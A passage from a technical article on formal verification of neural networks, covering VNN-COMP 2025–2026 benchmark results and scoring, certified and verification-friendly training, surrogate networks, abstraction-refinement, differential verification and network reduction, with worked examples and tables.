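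One benchmark comes directly from the hardness proofs. It consists of 100 random 3SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each, translated into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 questions. This is compatible with the theorems, because formulas of this size are often easy for modern solvers.

The overall percentage depends heavily on the choice of questions. The sentence benchmark alone supplies almost a third of them, and without it the winner's share falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the 2025 main track, or 95.4%. The lower share in 2026 does not mean that the tool became worse, because the participating teams, who vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, added several difficult ones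 that year. On the CIFAR-100 networks, its score rose from 129 to 160 out of 200, though the questions may have changed. On the transformers, it fell from 125 to 123.

### Timeouts and selected questions

A question in the competition counts as unsolved if the verifier crashes, answers "unknown" or times out. The time limits are short, at 20 seconds for each sentence question and about two minutes for each aircraft question.

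In a larger test, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%.

Kaulen then chose 60 of these questions for the 2026 competition, including 18 that had timed out in his test and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 (63%). The same verifier therefore looks much weaker on the selected questions than on the full test set, although the networks are identical.

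The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude images that a simple bounding method could verify. As a result, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties. On an unrelated malware benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

### Wrong verdicts

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unpenalized if no tool finds one.

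In 2026, the organizers recorded no wrong results for Vibecheck or PyRAT, one for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The totals include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

Scoring can be ambiguous. On a 2025 benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reported violations for all 50 questions, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Under the strict rule for checking counterexamples, all three tools received points for these answers. When the organizers allowed a numerical error of one millionth, all 30 reported proofs counted as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues explain that rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another.

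On the 2026 transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. The claims may be correct, but there was little chance of refuting them, because the designers had excluded images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks, and on the CIFAR-100 networks it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Its perfect score on the transformers is therefore weak evidence that these networks are easy to verify.

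### How the benchmarks differ from deployed models

Like deployed models, most of the benchmark networks have trained weights, and many include convolutions, skip connections and batch normalization. VGG-16 is a well-known architecture for classifying photographs, and the aircraft networks generate advice for pilots on how to turn to avoid a collision.

Other benchmarks simplify the systems they represent. One contains an object detector whose main component is much smaller than in the original design. Another replaces a tree of networks for searching databases with a single larger network, because verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between networks. The drone benchmark avoids trigonometric functions by approximating the physics with a small ReLU network.

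In the sentence benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies a 30-number version of them. The verifier analyses only this classifier and leaves out the language model, which is the largest component. The input box contains the numbers for automatically generated variants of a sentence, but another sentence with the same meaning may lie outside the box, in which case a proof about the box does not cover it.

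The largest benchmark network has 138 million parameters, whereas many language models have billions. Most input sets are simple boxes around known examples. A proof that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 doesn't cover a new camera angle or different weather.

### Smooth activations and transformers

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but no finite number of splits does the same for a smooth curve such as tanh or GELU. A verifier can instead enclose the curve between straight lines and split the input range into smaller intervals, where the lines fit more closely. It must also choose where to split, since zero is no longer the natural place.

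Transformers add another difficulty, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. The tightest linear bounds on their product are

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y).

At x = y = ½, these bounds allow any value from 0 to ½, although the product is ¼. Halving the range of x halves the largest gap between the bounds, from ½ to ¼, but further splits never remove it completely. A ReLU whose total z lies between −1 and 1 also has a largest gap of ½ if its lower bound is 0 for negative z and z for positive z, but one split at z = 0 removes it. If a smooth network satisfies a property with no margin, the property may therefore remain unproved after any finite number of splits.

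*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, a method that calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. It covers sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU activations, and the multiplications in transformers and recurrent networks. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

Smooth functions do not always make a benchmark difficult. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 questions about power-grid networks that contain sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions. It also solved all 72 questions about networks that combine ReLUs and sigmoids to classify distorted digits.

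It was less successful on the two vision transformers, even though they have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their designers also replaced layer normalization, which most transformers use, with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear operation after training. The 61.5% success rate is therefore for transformers with fewer obstacles to verification than most deployed ones. The rate is also lower than it would be on all test images, because easy ones were excluded.

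On the binarized traffic-sign networks, by contrast, the tools found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. The other nine may or may not hold. These results do not test the best methods for step activations, because the specialized logic solvers that Jia and Rinard and others developed for binarized networks did not take part.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

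Training can reduce the number of undecided neurons. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for each neuron, which depends on its bounds l and u:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If the bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1 unless a bound is near zero. For l = −1 and u = 3, the product is negative and the penalty is 0.96. Minimizing the total therefore tends to keep each neuron either on or off throughout the box around a training image.

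They also make weights sparse, because zero weights make the verifier's problem smaller. The table below gives results for one network architecture on handwritten digits, when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row after the first adds a technique to the row above.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
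| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| Small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| Some ReLUs removed or made linear | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour each, while the other rows have a limit of two minutes per image. Even with the longer limit, the verifier proved a far smaller share of images robust in the first row. Adding the penalty on undecided neurons raised the proved share to 94.33% and reduced the mean time to 0.49 seconds, with ordinary accuracy about half a percentage point lower than in the first row.

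Certified training builds the verifier's bounds into training more directly. For each training image, the program calculates bounds on the scores for every image in the surrounding box. It then penalizes the network if these bounds allow a wrong label to rank first. The six classifiers in Kaulen's test combine this method with training on attacked images:

| Dataset, permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
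|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy of 66.04% is well above the 45.93% that Xiao and colleagues achieved in 2018. The loss of accuracy is still considerable, because ordinary training commonly produces CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 90% accuracy.

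Verification timed out less often on the networks trained for 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255, even though their input boxes are four times as wide in every direction. This is probably because training for larger boxes leaves fewer undecided neurons. The earlier rule that a larger box leaves more neurons undecided applies to one fixed network, not to two networks trained differently.

Many competition networks were trained with verification, or at least robustness, in mind. The CIFAR-100 classifiers and one of the two transformers were trained using a verifier's bounds, and the sentence classifiers were trained on adversarial examples. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore evidence about how verifiers perform on networks prepared in these ways. An image classifier trained only for accuracy may be as hard to verify as the network in the first row of the digit table, or harder.

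### Changing one feature at a time

The digit table comes close to a controlled experiment, because only the training method changes while the architecture, dataset and verifier stay the same. The mean time falls from 2,970 to 6.4 seconds, so the architecture alone does not determine how hard a trained network is to verify. The CORA team's benchmark similarly combines one fully connected ReLU architecture with three datasets and three training methods. Ladner and colleagues report its results as a single total, so readers cannot compare the training methods.

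Kaulen's results show the effect of width alone, if the other training settings are comparable. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. If every timed-out image were robust, the standard network would be robust on 72.62% of images and the wide one on 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because it is harder to verify. At 8/255, widening the network barely changes the number of timeouts.

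A benchmark called Relusplitter changes the number of undecided neurons while keeping the network's function the same. Suppose that a neuron's total z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is on throughout the input set, but an equivalent formula is

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both ReLUs on the right are undecided, so this kind of rewrite makes verification harder without changing any output or verdict. The rewrite also relies on biases, which place the switching points inside the range of z.

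In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the Relusplitter questions and PyRAT 35.0%. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 questions in a new set, while SuperSimple, which never splits neurons, proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold. The published totals combine the original and rewritten networks, so they do not show how much harder the rewriting made each question.

Comparisons of activations are less well controlled. Jia and Rinard compared binarized and ReLU networks of the same architecture, but they used different training methods and verifiers for the two kinds. The large difference in solving time therefore cannot be attributed to the activation alone.

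Geng and colleagues trained matched networks with and without biases, but compared the networks' accuracy, not their verification time. Running a verifier on such pairs, with the same images and input boxes, would directly measure how biases affect that time. Counting the undecided neurons in each network would also show whether training had placed the switching points closer to the test images or further away.

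## Carrying a verdict from a simplified network to the original

Some competition benchmarks replace the system of interest with something simpler, such as a single network in place of a tree of networks. A network analysed in place of another is called a surrogate. A verdict on the surrogate applies to the original only if a relation between the two networks' outputs has been proved for every allowed input.

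Suppose that f is the original, g is the surrogate and the property is "output ≤ c". What follows for f depends on the relation:

| Relation on the input set | If g ≤ c everywhere | If g(x) > c at some input x |
|---|---|---|
| None known | nothing follows | run f on x |
| f and g differ by at most ε | f ≤ c + ε | f(x) > c − ε |
| f ≤ g | f ≤ c | run f on x |
| f = g | f ≤ c | f(x) > c |

Tests alone cannot establish any of these relations on a continuous input set. The relation must also hold for the arithmetic the deployed program uses.

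### The margin rule

Suppose that g(x) ≥ m and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x. Then

f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)) ≥ m − ε.

Proving g ≥ ε therefore proves f ≥ 0. If g(x) is below −ε at some input x, f(x) is negative and the original violates the property. If the lowest value of g lies between −ε and ε, the rule does not determine whether the original satisfies the property.

In the opening example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and g is the same network without the bias of −1. Lowering the input of a ReLU by 1 lowers its output by between 0 and 1, so g − f is always between 0 and 1. Since g ≥ 0 on the unit square, we can conclude only that f ≥ −1 there. This bound is the best possible, because f(1, 0) = −1.

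The step version h replaces both ReLUs with steps. For a total z between 0 and 1, the step's output exceeds the ReLU's by 1 − z. For larger totals, the ReLU's output exceeds the step's by z − 1. On the unit square, f and h differ by less than 1, but the difference can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, at (½, ½ + t), f is t and h is 1 for every small positive t. On [0,2]², the difference approaches 3 at (2, 2 − t) as t shrinks to 0, because f is 3 − 2t and h is 0 there.

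| Surrogate and input set | Bound on the surrogate | ε | Bound on f | Actual extreme of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g on [0,1]² | g ≥ 0 | 1 | f ≥ −1 | −1 |
| h on [0,1]² | h ≤ 1 | 1 | f ≤ 2 | 1 |
| h on [0,2]² | h ≤ 1 | 3 | f ≤ 4 | 3 |

The bounds from h are too high by 1 because the rule combines worst cases that occur at different inputs. The same can happen with g. On the small square [0, 0.1]², g and f differ by at most 0.2, so the rule gives f ≥ −0.2. But the difference reaches 0.2 only at (0.1, 0.1), where g is also 0.2. The true minimum of f is −0.1, at (0.1, 0).

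For a classifier, the correct label's lead must be more than twice the possible error in each score, because two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the simplified network gives the correct label a score of 5.0 and another label 4.7, and each score may be wrong by 0.2. The original's scores could then be 4.8 and 4.9, which changes the label. Li, Liu and colleagues prove this rule for pruning, which removes weights or neurons from a network, in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026). If pruning changes no score by more than τ, and the correct label leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network throughout the input set, the original is robust. If the correct label trails by 2τ or more in the pruned network at some input, the original is not robust.

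### How the difference grows through layers

For a deep network, finding the largest difference exactly can be as hard as verification itself. A cheaper bound follows the difference from layer to layer. Suppose that the outputs of one layer differ by at most ε. If the absolute weights into each neuron of the next layer add up to at most A, the neurons' totals differ by at most Aε, plus whatever the simplification changes in that layer. Call this new change δ. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so

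new ε ≤ A · old ε + δ.

In a network whose layers each have 100 inputs, with weights of average size 0.1, A is 10. Deleting biases of size 0.1 from every layer then gives error bounds of 0.1, 1.1, 11.1 and 111.1 after one, two, three and four layers. A four-layer classifier's top score would have to exceed the others by more than 222 for the verdict to carry over. Replacing ReLUs with steps gives larger bounds, because each layer can add an error of almost 1, or of z − 1 for a neuron whose total z exceeds 2.

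As with the compact proofs, the actual difference is usually much smaller than this worst case. Even for the two-neuron network f, the formula gives ε = 2 instead of 1, because it allows for a change in both neurons when only one neuron's bias is deleted.

Retraining the simplified network to imitate the original can make the actual difference between them small again. But it may also worsen the layer-by-layer bound, because it changes all the weights and so increases δ. The analyst then has to compare the two networks as complete functions. If people deploy the retrained network, they don't need this comparison, because the verdict already applies to that network.

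### Surrogates that over-approximate the original

A one-sided relation can avoid the loss of ε. Deleting the bias of −1 from f can only increase the output, so f ≤ g everywhere and every upper bound on g is also an upper bound on f. For example, g ≤ 2 on the unit square proves f ≤ 2 there. The proof that g ≥ 0 does not establish f ≥ 0, because f can be less than g.

A surrogate like g is called an abstraction, or over-approximation, of f for upper bounds. Its counterexamples can be spurious, meaning that the original network satisfies the property at those inputs. For example, the property "output ≤ 1" fails for g at (1, 1), but f(1, 1) is 1. The remedy is refinement, which makes the surrogate more like the original, here by restoring the bias.

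Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, automate this process for ReLU networks. Their program takes a network with one output, an input set and an upper limit on the output, and works as follows:

1. It splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. The outgoing weights of each copy all have the same sign, and increasing the copy's value either always raises the network's output or always lowers it.
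2. It merges copies of the same kind within a layer. The merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights if the copies raise the output, and the smallest if they lower it. Their outgoing weights are added together.
3. A verifier checks the merged network. A proof also covers the original.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program runs it through the original. If it is spurious, the program splits a merged neuron and returns to step 3.

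For example, merging the two neurons of

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

gives 2·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the original reaches at most 3 and the merged network at most 4. The merged network is therefore enough to prove a limit of 5. With a limit of 3, its counterexample (1, 0) is spurious, and with a limit of 2, the same counterexample is real.

Elboher and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that all biases are zero. They can do this because a bias can be written as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, so the merging rule applies to it as to any other weight. The rule works only when inputs are non-negative, because a larger weight lowers the total when it multiplies a negative number. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the network's own inputs can be, so an analyst may have to shift them first.

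The researchers tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 310 neurons each, counting inputs and outputs. They ran the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction and allowed 20 hours per question. The median times cover only questions that both versions solved.

| Questions | Solved without abstraction | Solved with abstraction | Median time without (seconds) | Median time with (seconds) |
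|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two safety properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 | 1,045 |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 | 0.026 |

On the robustness questions, abstraction was usually much faster but solved 88 fewer of them. The final surrogates had 104 neurons on average for these questions. Those for the safety properties averaged 385, more than the original network, because of the splitting in step 1. They were still easier to verify than the original, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the gain.

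Repeated refinement eventually undoes every merge, which leaves a network up to four times the size of the original. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such a scheme is useful only if it reaches a verdict before then. The order of refinement can matter too. In Elboher and colleagues' method, the surrogate depends only on which neurons are grouped together, but *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) also uses an operation called freezing and has to follow the order of its earlier steps when undoing them.

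*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons that behave similarly on the given input set. For example, many sigmoid neurons output values close to 1 for a given image. Suppose 50 such neurons always output between 0.98 and 1, and the next neuron gives each of them a weight of 0.1. Together they contribute between 4.9 and 5, so that interval can replace all 50. The simplified network therefore has intervals in place of some biases, and a proof about it must hold for every value in those intervals.

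*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses independent proof checking in such a case. The checker has to confirm both that the proof about the surrogate is valid and that the surrogate over-approximates the original.

Step functions can also serve as sound surrogates if they are used in pairs. Li and colleagues divide the range of each neuron's total into pieces and enclose the activation between a lower and an upper step function. For f on the unit square, pieces of width ¼ keep the two bounds on each ReLU at most ¼ apart and the bounds on f at most ½ apart, whereas a single step can be wrong by almost 1.

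Narrower pieces give tighter bounds, and Li and colleagues prove that with narrow enough pieces, their method settles every question whose true margin is not zero. The required width depends on a product of weight sizes across layers, much like the bound on ε above. They tested the method on 100 images of digits, using a sigmoid network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The share of questions settled approached 100% as the number of pieces per neuron rose from 2 to 64. At 64 pieces, a compact code for the choice of piece reduced the number of yes-or-no variables from 3,072 to 288. The proof covers the mathematical formulation, but Li and colleagues warn that numerical errors and imperfect searches can still affect an implementation.

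### Comparing two networks directly

Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks without first building an over-approximation of either. *NeuroDiff* (2020) takes two networks, a box of inputs and a tolerance ε. At every layer, it computes ranges for the neurons of both networks and for the differences between corresponding neurons.

Tracking differences matters because computing a separate range for each network ignores how their outputs are related. On the unit square, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for f and −1 to 2 for g, so g − f could lie anywhere between −2 and 3. Comparing neuron by neuron gives a difference of 0 to 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which yields the true range of g − f, 0 to 1. *ReluDiff* (2020) uses two identical networks as a basic test, where subtracting separate ranges can give a wide range of differences even though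 the true difference is zero.

In a deeper layer, with weights W and inputs x in one network and W′ and x′ in the other, the difference between the totals, apart from biases, is

Wx − W′x′ = W(x − x′) + (W − W′)x′.

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. When compression changes the weights only slightly, the second term is small. *SimCert* (2026) uses the similarity between the two networks to obtain tighter bounds than an analysis that ignores it. If pruning has removed whole neurons, *SimCert* replaces them with zeros so that the layers still match in size.

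*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that splits the input box when its bounds are too loose. The paper compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN on pairs of networks in which the second is a pruned version of the first, in some cases with further training. α,β-CROWN has to treat each pair as one larger network.

| Networks and property | VeryDiff: proofs / counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proofs / counterexamples |
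|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, outputs within ε | 150 / 153 | 121 / 150 |
| Handwritten digits, outputs within ε | 352 / 62 | 175 / 110 |
| Particle physics, same label when confident | 77 / not reported | 18 / not reported |

VeryDiff proved more properties in all three cases, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits. On the particle physics networks, VeryDiff had a median speedup of 324 times on the questions both tools solved. VeryDiff is not a complete verifier, because it splits only the inputs.

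Two networks with similar outputs can still choose different labels. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 in one network can become 0.49 and 0.51 in the other, although each score changes by only 0.02. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is co-NP-complete, and they found that tracking the differences between the networks slowed this check down. A bound on the difference helps only when the first network's label has a clear lead, but the networks must agree even on inputs where that lead is tiny.

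They therefore require agreement only where the first network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of 0.9 implies that the top score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. By the margin rule, the second network must then assign the same label if each of its scores is within about 1.1 of the first network's. This makes proofs possible on larger input sets, where pruning almost always changes some labels, but it gives no guarantee for inputs where the first network's confidence is below δ.

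The best way to compare networks also depends on the size of the input set. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between a network and its quantized version by analysing each separately and subtracting the results. It uses zonotopes, shapes that record how several values depend on the same inputs, instead of intervals. For the two smallest input boxes tested, the paper's more precise method produced error bounds about 70–85% narrower on average than an established differential method, in 65–80% less time. For larger boxes, the differential method gave tighter bounds.

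An analyst can also reuse parts of a proof instead of its conclusion. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes combinations of neurons' on/off states that the original network's proof ruled out and checks whether they remain impossible in a compressed network. Many remained impossible after quantization. Pruning changed the relations between neurons more, so the remaining search required more computation, and the method's overall speed was sometimes unsatisfactory.

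### Rewriting a network without changing its function

If the simplified network computes the same function as the original on the input set, any verdict about one holds for the other. Adding an input fixed at 1, for example, removes biases without changing the function. Other such rewrites make the network smaller by removing stable neurons, which are either always on or always off across the allowed inputs.

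In the earlier box around (0.6, 0.2), where each input may change by 0.15, the second neuron of f is always on, so f equals

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − x₁ + x₂

throughout the box. Outside it, the two formulas can differ. At (0, 1), f is 0 and the new formula gives 1, so the analyst has to repeat the reduction for each new input set.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) applies this to whole networks. Its program takes a ReLU network and an input set and bounds each neuron's total. It deletes neurons that are always off. Neurons that are always on act as linear functions, so the program combines them into at most as many neurons as the next layer contains. It works backwards from the output, where layers are usually small.

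The combined neurons must also stay on. If a combined total ranges from −1 to 3, for example, the program adds a bias of 1 to keep it non-negative and subtracts the resulting constant in the next layer. The reduced version of a bias-free network may therefore have biases.

Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had on average about a tenth as many ReLU neurons as the originals, and in the best case 95 times fewer. The reduction itself took at most 3.5 seconds on average for any network. The gain in verification speed was much smaller:

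| Network | ReLU neurons before | ReLU neurons after (average) | Speedup of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1,536 | 992 | 1.12 |
| Large residual network, CIFAR-100 | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.52 |
| Average of all 12 | – | – | 1.52 |

The likely reason is that the verifier already treats stable neurons as linear, and the reduction leaves in place the undecided neurons that force it to split cases. Even so, α,β-CROWN verified 11 more properties within its 300-second time limit. The verifier PRIMA sped up by a factor of 1.99 on average, although it became slower on one of the convolutional networks.

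Deciding whether a neuron is stable is itself NP-hard. Zhong and colleagues use fast bounds that may miss some stable neurons, which makes the reduced network larger than necessary but never incorrect. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, instead find all stable neurons by solving a single optimization problem. On CIFAR-10, their method had a median speedup of 183 times over the previous one. It could remove up to 56% of the connections, but only in networks trained with a penalty that favours small weights, and it can remove little from a network with few stable neurons.

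### Replaying a counterexample

When no relation between the networks is known, a counterexample to the surrogate is still useful. The analyst can check that the input belongs to the original input set, run the original network on it and see whether the output violates the property. This single run usually takes far less computation than verification. It should use the deployed program, with its number format.

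A real counterexample proves that the original network violates the property, however poorly the surrogate approximates it elsewhere. For example, (½, 0) proves that h violates "output ≥ 0". A spurious counterexample leaves the question open, because another input could still violate the property. If the surrogate satisfies the property, there is no counterexample to replay on the original.

### Arguments by analogy

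All the methods above relate two particular networks that accept the same inputs. But researchers often study a small network because they expect a pattern in it to appear in larger networks too. No bound on f − g can support this step, because the larger networks may have different inputs, tasks and components, or may not exist yet. Even if the pattern is proved for the small network, its appearance in other networks remains a prediction.

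Such a prediction needs evidence from more than two sizes. In the Alignment Research Center's work on finding the second-largest number, the analysis succeeded on the networks with 10 and 32 parameters but not on the one with 432. Likewise, removing biases hardly changed accuracy on the smaller datasets of Geng and colleagues but lowered it on ImageNet. A convincing study would predict the result for the next size before measuring it, and would include sizes close to those of the networks it is meant to describe.

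It also needs many training runs with different random seeds, because training can produce different solutions to the same task. About a third of Yip and colleagues' addition networks did not have matching main frequencies in every neuron, so a researcher who trained just one could easily have got an exception. A pattern that appears in all of five independent runs could still be absent from up to 45% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without an exception, and the result applies only to networks of the same size trained the same way.

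Researchers should also restore the components they left out, first one at a time and then together, because restoring them only one at a time can miss interactions. For example, batch normalization adds its own constant, so comparing layers with and without biases may show no difference if both use batch normalization, but could show one if neither does.

Finally, the experiments have to measure what the prediction is about. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that networks with and without biases are equally easy to verify. Showing that would require matched pairs to have similar solving times at every size, across seeds and with the missing components restored.
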